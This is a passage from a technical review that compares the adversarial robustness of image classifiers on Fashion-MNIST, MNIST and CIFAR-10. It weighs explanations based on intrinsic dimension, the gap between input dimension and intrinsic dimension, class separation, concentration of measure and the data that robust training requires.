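In two dimensions, half of all images have a second neighbour at least 41% farther away than the first. That percentage drops to 4.7% in 15 dimensions and 2.2% in 32. The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates the dimension d from the observed ratios of these two distances. A related maximum-likelihood method uses k neighbours and sets 1/d to the average of log(rₖ/rⱼ) over the nearest k − 1, where rⱼ is the distance to the jth neighbour.

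Local PCA (principal component analysis) takes a small group of neighbouring images, finds the perpendicular directions in which they vary most, and counts how many are needed to account for nearly all the variation.

The table combines estimates from Haldar and colleagues with estimates from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which used the maximum-likelihood method with 3 to 20 neighbours.

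| Images | Input dimension | Local PCA (Haldar) | Two nearest neighbours (Haldar) | Maximum likelihood (Pope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 15 | 7–13 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 3,072 | – | – | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 32 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | – | – | 26–43 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 320×320 | 307,200 | 12 | 31 | – |

Which dataset has the higher intrinsic dimension depends on the method. CIFAR-10 has about twice the dimension of MNIST in both neighbour-based columns, but about a quarter of it by local PCA. Local PCA gives little weight to directions in which the images vary only slightly, and neighbouring photographs may differ mainly in a few broad patterns such as overall brightness. The same method can also give conflicting results. Using the two-nearest-neighbours method, Pope and colleagues got 15 for MNIST, as Haldar and colleagues did,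 but only 11 for CIFAR-10. Another method gave 96 for CIFAR-10.

To check their preferred method, Pope and colleagues used a network that generates pictures of dogs from 128 input numbers. They varied only a chosen number of the inputs and fixed the rest, so the intrinsic dimension of the pictures could not exceed that number. The estimates were near 10 with 10 free inputs, but only about 20 to 32 with 64 or 128, so the method probably underestimates high dimensions when it has only 10,000 pictures. When the team added random noise in 2,560 directions to CIFAR-10, the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197.

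Neither paper estimates the intrinsic dimension of Fashion-MNIST, but CIFAR-10 has the larger dimension gap regardless. Fashion-MNIST has 784 pixels, so its gap can't exceed 784, while CIFAR-10's gap would be 2,872 even if its true intrinsic dimension were 200. If clothing images have an intrinsic dimension similar to that of digits, CIFAR-10 also has the higher intrinsic dimension. Comparing only these two datasets can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of intrinsic dimension.

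The comparison across these datasets also can't separate the dimension gap from the pixel count. The gap is at least 95% of the input dimension for every dataset in the table, so the two rise together.

### Weights that training leaves at random

The simplest mechanism comes from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units and gives an image x the score

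N(x) = u₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ · max(0, wₘ·x)

The sign of the score decides between two classes. Training changes only the weight vectors w, which start out random.

Each step of training adds a combination of training images to each weight vector. If every image lies in the same flat subspace, so does every step, and the part of each weight vector perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. For example, if one corner pixel is black in all the training images, its weight is always multiplied by 0, so the weight does not affect the score and training never changes it. An attacker who brightens the pixel makes that random weight affect the score.

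Let n be the input dimension, g the number of unused directions, and k the number of hidden units that are switched on for a given image. Melamed and colleagues proved that the part of the score's gradient lying in the unused directions almost always has a length of at least

√(k/m · g/(2n))

If half the units are on and nearly all the directions are unused, the length is at least about 0.5.

A large gradient alone doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so they also constructed one. They added up the leftover random parts of the weight vectors, with a plus sign for units that push the score away from the current label and a minus sign for units that support it. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. A step along this sum therefore raises the input to each opposing unit and lowers the input to each supporting one, with little interference between them.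 The same direction works for many images, and the ℓ2 change needed is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(n/g)

where k′ is the number of opposing units that are switched on.

The gap g is nearly as large as the input dimension n, so √(n/g) is about 1.01 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. At equal scores, the formula therefore gives nearly the same ℓ2 change for both datasets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' √n rule does too, and both leave the same part of the measured difference between the datasets unexplained.

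The construction also requires g to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²n), which allows at most eight hidden units for images of CIFAR-10's size and three for images of Fashion-MNIST's size. The gradient result has no such limit. If a quarter of the units are on and opposed to the label, the construction guarantees an adversarial example for an image with a score of 1 only within an ℓ2 distance of 45, which is farther apart than any two Fashion-MNIST images can be.

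Real images lie only roughly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10, and 153 directions do so for MNIST. The remaining 5% is spread over the other directions, so training still adjusts the weights along them, but slowly.

If leftover random weights are the problem, two easy remedies are to start training with smaller weights or to penalise large ones throughout. Melamed and colleagues proved that either can make their network considerably more robust to changes in the unused directions, and their experiments suggest that deeper networks may benefit too.

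### A theorem for fully trained networks

Haldar and colleagues object that this vulnerability comes from stopping training early. If training continues until the network converges, its weight vectors become combinations of training images, and the random parts that Melamed's attack uses no longer contribute to the output. Their own theorem covers networks trained to convergence and does not depend on the starting weights.

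In their set-up, the data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Within a cluster, the images vary in d dimensions. An embedding that preserves distances places the images in a space of n dimensions, which has g = n − d extra dimensions. Each cluster then gets its own random shift, which changes each of the n coordinates by a typical amount τ, and each image gets a little noise. The classifier is again a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but training adjusts both layers.

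The shift is the same for every image in a cluster, so it helps the network recognise the cluster. Part of each weight vector responds only to the shift, and for images from the dataset this part adds a constant to the unit's input. Haldar and colleagues call these parts "volatile biases" because an attacker can change that constant. The off-manifold attack moves an image along the difference between the two classes' shifts.

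The theorem gives upper bounds, up to constant factors, on the change needed. Here c is the share of clusters in the smaller class.

| Attack | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | d / (c√(kgτ²)) | d√(2 log 2g) / (cgτ) |
| On-manifold | √d / (c√(k(2 + τ²))) | (√d + τ√(2 log 2d)) / (c(2 + τ²)) |

With d and τ fixed, the off-manifold ℓ2 bound shrinks as 1/√g. But the theorem also requires the clusters to stay well separated, which limits τ² to about d/n. If τ² is set to d/n, the ℓ2 bound levels off at about √(d/k)/c as the gap grows, which is no smaller than the on-manifold bound. The off-manifold ℓ∞ bound keeps falling towards zero, roughly as √(log g / g), because the change is spread over more pixels.

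The gap rises from 769 on MNIST to 3,040 on CIFAR-10, which alone would lower the ℓ∞ bound by a factor of 1.8. But the bound also grows with the intrinsic dimension d, which rises from 15 to 32, so the net fall is only a factor of about 1.25. The ℓ2 bound rises by almost half, whereas the measured ℓ2 change was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. These are upper bounds, so the true distances need not change as the bounds do, but the theorem does not predict the measured difference.

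A higher intrinsic dimension makes the network more robust here partly because each cluster's centre is assumed to lie √d from the origin, which puts clusters with more dimensions farther apart. Ribeiro and Schön's linear example depended on a similar choice of scaling.

With the constants given in the proofs, the theorem also requires an intrinsic dimension d above about two million, which is more than the number of pixel values in any image discussed here. A more careful proof could probably lower that figure. For now, the theorem suggests how attack strength might scale but provides no guarantees for real image datasets.

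The off-manifold directions in this model help to predict the label, because the clusters differ along them even though images within a cluster do not, so these directions are not really unused either. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) locates the leftover sensitivity in such directions. It proves for a simple linear model that a network that fits its labels as well as possible must respond to every input that helped to determine them, even if that input is irrelevant where people later use the network.

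### Grey borders and larger photographs

Haldar and colleagues first tested their predictions on artificial data with an intrinsic dimension of 100. As they raised the input dimension, a growing share of an unrestricted attack pointed off the manifold. Making the initial weights a hundred times smaller, or penalising large weights, made the network only slightly more robust. This is evidence that leftover random weights are not the main cause, at least for these networks.

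The ℓ∞ size of on-manifold attacks also fell towards zero, although the theorem's bound for them does not shrink as the gap grows. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's random embedding, which spreads the on-manifold directions over all the coordinates too. A shrinking ℓ∞ size therefore does not show that an attack uses directions the data leave empty.

They then added a uniform grey border to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide enlarges the picture from 28×28 to 34×34 and raises the input dimension from 784 to 1,156. Distances between images do not change, so the intrinsic dimension stays the same. As the border widened, a small convolutional network became easier to fool. The ℓ2 change needed to fool it fell and then levelled off, as their theory predicts. The same network showed the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST, where they averaged results over 30 training runs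 and tested only ℓ∞ attacks.

A classifier that cropped out the border would be as robust as before, so the loss of robustness must come from the classifier that training produces. The ℓ2 size of the perturbations also falls, whereas the √n rule predicts that it stays constant. But the added pixels may be unusually useful to an attacker, because grey pixels can be made darker or lighter, while the black background of a clothing picture can only be made lighter. Testing a black border would show how much this matters.

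Borders add pixels without content, so the team also tested photographs of dogs and churches from ImageNet at 64×64, 128×128 and 320×320 pixels. The input dimension rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, but the two-nearest-neighbours estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. The team trained 30 ResNet-18 networks at each size, all with about 99% accuracy, and attacked them with PGD at ℓ∞ budgets up to 16/255. Networks trained on larger photographs were more vulnerable.

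This fits the dimension-gap view and the pixel-count view equally well, because only the extra pixels widened the gap. The network's filters also covered a smaller part of the scene at higher resolution, as in Shafahi and colleagues' test on enlarged digits. A better test would add pixels with independent random values, which raise the input and intrinsic dimensions equally and leave the gap unchanged.

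### Where the dimension gap gives the wrong answer

Shafahi and colleagues' comparison of 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10 is a harder test for this view. By the two-nearest-neighbours estimates, the gap between pixel-space dimension and intrinsic dimension is about 3,121 for the enlarged digits and 3,040 for CIFAR-10. The photographs were far more vulnerable, whereas the digits would have been slightly easier to attack if the gap were the main cause.

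Data can also be vulnerable when its intrinsic dimension is almost equal to the dimension of the input space. Gilmer and colleagues' spheres in 500 dimensions have an intrinsic dimension of 499, which leaves one unused direction, and the attack found misclassified points nearby without moving in that direction.

Conversely, a classifier can resist attack even when the pictures leave many directions unused. In Tanay and Griffin's pictures, one half is random noise and the other is plain black or white, which leaves about 5,000 directions unused. Their linear classifier still resisted attack because its training penalised large weights, which made it insensitive to those directions.

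Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by closing the gap, because the attacked images surround each original in every direction and so together fill all n dimensions. This would explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and Shafahi and colleagues, found that adversarial training nearly removed the extra vulnerability of enlarged images. But then the gap could not explain why, after adversarial training, attacks on Fashion-MNIST still needed an ℓ2 change about three times as large as attacks on CIFAR-10 did.

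### Intrinsic dimension as a cause in itself

Photographs may instead be more vulnerable because they use more directions. One possible reason is that an image's nearest neighbours are closer to equidistant in higher dimensions. Suppose a classifier gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set, and the second-nearest neighbour has a different label. In 32 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically only about 2% farther away, so moving the image towards it by about 2% of that distance is usually enough to change the label. In 15 dimensions, the image must move almost 5%. Neural networks do not classify this way, but they may also be worse at separating images whose neighbours are nearly equidistant.

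Pope and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension affects how hard a dataset is to learn. They generated 32×32 pictures of two dog breeds with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs and trained ResNet-18 networks to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the networks needed more training pictures to reach a given error rate. Enlarging the pictures to as much as 256×256 by copying pixels made almost no difference. If errors on ordinary images and adversarial examples are linked, as they are on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, a higher intrinsic dimension could make photographs easier to attack. Pope and colleagues did not attack their networks, so they did not test this.

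The estimates of intrinsic dimension at least put the datasets in the right order. Pope and colleagues resized all the images to 32×32 and compared pairs of classes. With one setting of the method, the estimates were 9.8 for MNIST, 11.6 for house numbers, 15.9 for CIFAR-10 and 19.8 for ImageNet. Intrinsic dimension could therefore help explain why CIFAR-10 was more vulnerable than enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixels.

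Unused directions can't explain everything, though. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10 (11 to 23, compared with 13 to 26), yet its networks are less robust. CIFAR-100's finer labels are a more likely reason.

### The images that a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed measuring the network instead of the data. For each class, they consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If this set spreads through nearly all of pixel space, they argue, any photograph will be close to an image that the network assigns to a different class.

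To collect samples from the set, they start with random static and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in the class, until the confidence passes 90%. They describe the resulting images with two measures. One is two nearest neighbours. The other, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along perpendicular directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

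If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with nine times as much variance in one as in the other, the ratio is about 1.2.

On CIFAR-10, an undefended WideResNet had a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, while the photographs in a class had a ratio of about 10. The two-nearest-neighbours estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of more than 130,000, compared with about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, gave about the same result for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

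Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets by both measures. In the most robust ones, the participation ratio was about 250, still far above that of the photographs. Random static was also farther from the sets of the more robust networks. On ImageNet, the team used only the participation ratio, with a confidence threshold of 80%, and found that the ratio again fell as robust accuracy rose.

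A few samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks are recognisable as dogs, horses or deer, but nearly all the others look like noise. The recognisable samples come from the classes with the lowest participation ratios, which are between 80 and 140 in one network.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

For undefended networks, the participation ratio may mostly describe the static that the search began with. Static alone, measured from a million samples, has a ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's. The two undefended classifiers had almost exactly these ratios, so the search evidently had to change the static very little to succeed. A robust network requires larger changes, which replace more of the static and lower the ratio. The ratio would then be another measure of how easily small changes alter a network's output, and its correlation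 with robust accuracy would be expected whether or not dimension affects robustness.

Confidence also affects the comparison. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. A 90% threshold therefore includes typical photographs for a standard network but excludes them for a robust one. Rescaling a network's output scores changes its confidence but not its labels, so the set of inputs above the threshold can also shrink while robust accuracy stays the same.

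The comparison with people has a similar problem, because the team measured every image that a classifier would accept but, for people, only the photographs in the dataset. A person would also accept a cat photograph with slight noise in any or all of its 3,072 pixel values, so the set of images that people accept also extends in every direction, although probably much less far.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric argument for why dimension should matter. They replace the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the n-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

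(n − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where R is its average radius and the second term counts only when √(d/6) is larger than R. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds a sixth to the squared distance. At CIFAR-10's size, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Even the smaller figure corresponds to an ℓ2 change of about 7, some 65 times the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The model gives a reason for distance to fall as dimension rises, but it does not explain why adversarial examples are so close.

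The networks in the comparison differ in architecture, training data and training method as well as in dimension, and none was trained to lower its dimension. An experiment could train networks to do so, without using attacked images, and check whether robust accuracy rises. It would also need to include Fashion-MNIST networks to help explain the difference between clothing and photographs, since Salvatore and colleagues studied only photographs. If undefended Fashion-MNIST networks also accept images throughout almost all of their 784 dimensions, the measure could still distinguish robust networks from fragile ones, but it would not explain why the two datasets differ.

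## The view that robust classifiers exist but training misses them

A classifier that withstands every attack within the usual limits on perturbation size may exist for photographs as well as for clothing. In that case, classifiers of photographs are more vulnerable because training fails to find a robust one, even though the images allow it. The simplest evidence is that images with different labels are much farther apart than an attacker is allowed to move them.

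### Distances between pictures with different labels

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest one with a different label. They used MNIST, a set of house-number images, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which has only some of ImageNet's classes. The table gives the smallest distances they found.

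| Dataset | Budget in the study | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training picture | Half the smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5/255 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 94/255 |
| House numbers | 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 12/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 27/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3/255 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 23/255 |

The budget should be compared with half the distance, because an attacker can move two pictures towards each other until they meet. Half the distance exceeds the budget in every row, and would also exceed the more common budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for ImageNet. The house-number figure leaves out three of 73,257 training pictures, because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two noisy pictures.

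Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if any two pictures that could occur in different classes are at least 2r apart. One such classifier gives each point in pixel space the label of the nearest class. A picture of a sneaker is at distance zero from the sneaker class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the sneaker class and more than r from every other class, so it keeps its label. The classifier therefore makes no errors on the original pictures or on pictures changed by less than r.

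However, the classifier must be built from pictures of every possible sneaker. One built only from the training pictures can fail, because a new sneaker may be closer to an ankle boot in the training set than to any sneaker there. Separation between classes is also weak evidence that a rule can be learned. If all pictures in a dataset are at least 2r apart, then any labelling keeps the classes at least 2r apart, even one chosen by coin flips. A robust classifier exists for those random labels too, but no one could learn it well enough to label new pictures.

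In these measurements, photographs of different classes are too far apart for near-overlap to explain why attacks succeed. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 27/255, while the undefended networks described earlier failed after average changes equivalent to 0.5/255 or 1/255 in each pixel value.

### The least possible error for two classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, made a similar comparison that included Fashion-MNIST. They computed the lowest error rate any classifier could have under attack on a given set of pictures from two classes.

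If two pictures with different labels are at most 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the picture halfway between them. A classifier gives that picture one label, so it gets at least one of the two originals wrong. If the largest possible set of such pairs, with no picture used twice, contains 600 pairs among 4,000 pictures, every classifier makes at least 600 errors, or 15%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier makes no more errors than that. Their proof uses optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for matching two pictures is 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise.

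The experiment used 2,000 training pictures from each of classes 3 and 7. In the standard numbering, these are dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the ℓ∞ budget reached 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error rose above zero only after 0.2, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255.

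Under an ℓ2 budget, reducing the best possible accuracy to the level of guessing took a much larger change on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST or MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the photograph classes are better separated. Part of the difference in ℓ2 size comes from image size, since the same difference per pixel value gives twice the ℓ2 distance on a CIFAR-10 image.

Actual networks did worse on the photographs. Adversarial training stopped converging at an ℓ2 budget of 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST, 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The budget at which training failed was therefore 3.2 times as large on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, or 6.3 times as large per pixel value. The average changes needed to fool the adversarially trained networks in the 2020 bit-plane paper differed by almost the same factors, 3.1 and 6.1. If the distance between classes set the limit, training should have tolerated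 a larger ℓ2 budget on the photographs.

Two features of the experiment favour clothing. Dresses and sneakers have very different outlines, while cats and horses are both animals photographed in varied poses, so the comparison might have been closer with shirts and pullovers. The computed limits are also probably too low, because a sample of 2,000 pictures per class contains fewer confusable pairs than the full range of possible pictures. This bias could be larger for photographs because they vary more, so a sample of that size misses more of the possible pictures.

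### Errors that an attacker can hardly reach

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked how robust a classifier could be if it still made some errors on ordinary pictures. They tested the premise of Gilmer and colleagues' argument about spheres, that even a small set of errors must lie close to almost every point. To do this, they searched real datasets for a set of errors close to as few other pictures as possible.

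For ℓ∞ attacks, their method groups the pictures in the densest parts of the dataset into clusters and encloses each cluster in a box. It then enlarges every box by ε on each side and treats everything outside the enlarged boxes as errors. Pictures inside the original boxes are safe because no permitted change moves them outside the enlarged ones. The method adjusts how many pictures it encloses until the errors make up a chosen share of the dataset. The estimated error under attack is then the share of pictures outside the original boxes.

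The table lists these estimates alongside the error rates of networks trained to resist attacks. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the last column uses the strongest results described earlier.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Error without attack in the estimate | Estimated error under attack | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.4% | 8.3% | 10.7% (2018) | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 5.9% | 11.6% | 31.6% (2017) | 20.9% (2020) |
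| House numbers | 0.03 | 8.6% | 13.8% | – | 36.8% (2020) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 14.2% | 29.2% | 53.0% (2018) | 28.9% (2023) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 53.0% (2018) | 28.9% (2023) |

The house-number network is the best one Yang and colleagues trained, at a budget of 0.031. When Mahloujifar and colleagues wrote, the best MNIST network was close to the estimate, while the CIFAR-10 network was 24 points above it. They concluded that concentration of measure could not be the only reason photograph classifiers are vulnerable.

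Since then, the best listed CIFAR-10 network has slightly beaten the 29.2% estimate. This is possible because the estimate covers only error regions made from boxes. A better search could find error regions that are even harder to reach, so the true minimum may be much lower.

The ℓ2 results suggest that an error below 18.1% is possible under the ℓ∞ attack. For ℓ2 attacks, Mahloujifar and colleagues built the error region from balls instead of boxes. On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.1% of the test images grew to contain only 5.8% when it was expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49, and 6.6% when expanded by 0.98. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74. If the error kept rising at the same rate, it would be about 8% at 1.74, so a classifier with this error region would also have an error of at most about 8% under the ℓ∞ attack.

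On Fashion-MNIST, the same ℓ2 method found 7.8% at a budget of 1.58 and 16.2% at 3.16, again starting from about 5%. Scaling the budget down to a change of 8/255 per pixel value gives roughly 7%, close to the 8% for CIFAR-10. By this rough calculation, the best possible classifiers would be about equally robust on clothing and on photographs, whereas real networks differ greatly in robustness between the two.

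However, these error regions may not resemble a real classifier's mistakes. The search ignores the labels and can place all the errors on isolated, unusual pictures, while a network tends to confuse similar classes, such as pullovers and coats. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this by restricting the search according to how uncertain the labels are. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) keeps the original question but searches among regions on one side of a flat surface.

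### When the images allow a robust classifier

A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, but localisation alone does not guarantee that such a classifier exists. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* specifies how localised that class must be and gives a stronger condition that does guarantee a robust classifier. Inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and ε is measured in ℓ2 on that scale.

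Suppose that a classifier's error under attack is at most δ. For at least one class, there must then be a region that contains a share of at least 1 − δ of the class and has a volume of at most

C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of all the points that the classifier gives that label. If the classes are equally common, every class must meet a looser version of this condition.

The proof bounds the volume of the safe part of a label's territory, which consists of the points at least ε from any other label. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a theorem about the volumes of combined shapes, enlarging a region of volume V by ε raises the nth root of its volume to at least V^(1/n) + εB^(1/n), where B is the volume of the unit ball. The enlarged safe part still fits inside the territory, whose volume C is at most B. The safe part's volume is therefore at most C(1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below C · exp(−nε).

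The second condition also requires the classes to be separated. Each class needs a region that holds all but a share δ of its images, and at most a share γ of its images may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. There is then a classifier whose error under attack is at most δ + γ. It labels everything within ε of a region with that region's class, leaving out the few places where these areas overlap. Yang and colleagues' separation is the special case where δ and γ are both zero.

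An example on a sphere shows how the earlier impossibility results can fail to apply to such data. One class lies in a cap within 0.1 radians of a pole, with every distance from the pole up to 0.1 equally likely. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The first class has infinite density at the pole, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound guarantees nothing. A flat cut at the cap's edge separates the classes, and in high dimensions an attacker who can move points by 0.01 causes errors almost only on the outermost tenth of the cap, which holds about 5% of all the data.

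### Measuring how localised real pictures are

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the first of these conditions on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators. They shrank each set to several sizes and estimated how much of the cube of possible images each class fills.

Their method finds perpendicular directions in which the pictures of a class vary and draws the smallest box along those directions that contains them all. The volume of the box is the product of its n side lengths. They report

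λ = −ln(volume) / n

which describes the typical side of the box. A λ of 0.80 corresponds to a side of about 0.45 (the geometric mean over all directions), and a λ of 2.91 to a side of about 0.05. If λ stayed constant as pictures grew, the volume would shrink exponentially with the number of pixel values. In fact, λ rose, so the volume shrank even faster. The table gives the average over the classes of each dataset, with λ for the whole dataset in brackets.

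| Picture size | Pixel values | Vegetable seeds | Food | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 0.80 (0.43) | 0.82 (0.65) | 1.28 (1.17) |
| 48×48 | 6,912 | 1.34 (0.90) | 1.17 (0.96) | 1.66 (1.53) |
| 64×64 | 12,288 | 1.82 (1.35) | 1.53 (1.26) | 2.02 (1.87) |
| 96×96 | 27,648 | 2.91 (2.31) | 2.27 (1.86) | 2.70 (2.46) |

Even the least localised of these average classes makes the impossibility theorem for the cube useless. At 32×32 pixels in colour, a λ of 0.80 gives the box a volume of exp(−0.80 × 3,072), or exp(−2,458). The peak density U is at least the inverse of that volume, about 10¹⁰⁶⁷. The theorem guarantees adversarial examples for some of the class only once

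πε² + ln(2πε) > 2,458

which requires an ε of about 28. The cube's diagonal is √3,072, or 55.4, so the attacker would need to cross half of it. With that budget, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier could resist. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10, which has pictures of this size, is 0.5.

The bound is no more useful for large pictures. It becomes informative when the mean squared error exceeds roughly λ/π, which is 0.25 for the seeds at 32×32 and 0.93 at 96×96, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. Successful attacks in the same study typically needed an error between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

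The exact values of λ are less certain than this conclusion. A class with 300 pictures varies in at most 299 directions, so its box has no volume in 3,072 dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the true distribution. In many directions, the length of the box's side may depend more on how much the editing changed the pictures than on how much real seeds differ.

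The shortage of pictures also exaggerates the rise in λ with resolution. At 96×96, there are barely more pictures than dimensions, which makes the narrowest sides of the box look too short. For independent, normally distributed data, the standard formula gives an error in λ of about 0.4 at 96×96 and 0.03 at 32×32, compared with a rise of 2.1 in λ for the seeds. Edited copies of the same picture are not independent, so the real error could be larger.

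Another problem is that a whole dataset is nearly as localised as one of its classes, particularly for the generated pictures, as the bracketed figures show. Most of the localisation therefore comes from what all the pictures share, such as neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and would remain if the classes overlapped completely. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test for the separation that the second condition requires, and they consider such a test generally intractable for real images.

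The datasets tested did not include Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. Clothing pictures would probably be even more localised than these photographs, because the black corners of clothing pictures hardly vary. But if photographs are already so localised that they are far from meeting the theorem's conditions, extra localisation can't explain through that theorem why clothing classifiers are more robust.

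### Robustness that does not carry over to new pictures

If robust classifiers exist for photographs, an experiment by Yang and colleagues may help explain why training finds worse ones. They trained networks on PGD examples, then attacked the networks with ten steps of PGD on both the training and test pictures.

| Dataset | Budget | Robust accuracy, training pictures | Robust accuracy, test pictures | Difference in points |
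|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 2.7 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 79.9% | 54.2% | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.5% | 43.5% | 49.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 90.5% | 82.3% | 8.2 |

The CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on 93.5% of the photographs it had trained on. It evidently had enough capacity to be robust on tens of thousands of photographs, and the attacks used in training were strong enough to make it so. That robustness did not transfer to new photographs. The small difference on Restricted ImageNet is not evidence that larger photographs are easier, because the budget there was a sixth of the CIFAR-10 budget.

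Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that training may miss robust classifiers because it uses too few examples. They proved that, even in a simple model of data, learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate, whatever the training method or type of network. They found a similar gap in experiments on popular image datasets.

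Bhagoji and colleagues restate the model and analyze it more precisely. Each picture is a list of n values, and each value is a weak signal plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The signal is the same for every picture in a class and has the opposite sign in the other class. A learner can estimate the signal by reversing the signs of the examples from the second class and then averaging all the examples. It can use this average as the weights of a linear classifier.

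Suppose the signal in each value has a typical size s, where s² = 2/√n. One example is then enough for about 97% accuracy. The example contains much more noise than signal, but over n values the signal adds 2√n to the score, while the noise mostly cancels and leaves a random error of about √n.

An attacker who can change each value by s/2 follows the signs of the weights, so the changes add up over the noisy weights as well as the useful ones. With 784 values, they shift the score by about 87, while the signal contributes only 56, so accuracy falls to about 15%. Averaging more examples removes noise from the weights and leaves the attacker less to exploit. This learner needs about 3 examples to reach a robust accuracy of even 50% with 784 values, 5 with 3,072 and 37 with 150,528.

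The number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to √n, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can improve on this by more than a factor of order log n. Ordinary accuracy needs only one example, whatever the value of n. Under this model, a CIFAR-10 classifier would need about twice as much data as a Fashion-MNIST classifier to be equally robust, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, while Fashion-MNIST has 60,000.

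In the model, each value has independent noise, so each one adds something new for the learner to estimate. Copying pixels would not increase the number of examples needed, because a classifier could average the copies first. On this view, extra pixels are therefore not harmful in themselves. That fits Shafahi and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks were about equally robust to a given change per pixel on digits of three sizes.

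Schmidt and colleagues also analysed data in which each value can take only two levels, such as black and white. A classifier for such data can first round every value to the nearer level. On a scale from 0 to 1, this undoes any attack that changes each value by less than 0.5, so robustness requires no extra training examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robust accuracy on them was only 2.7 percentage points lower for test pictures than for training pictures. Rounding would erase the grey shades that distinguish some clothes, and would damage photographs even more. By this argument, Fashion-MNIST should again fall between MNIST and CIFAR-10.
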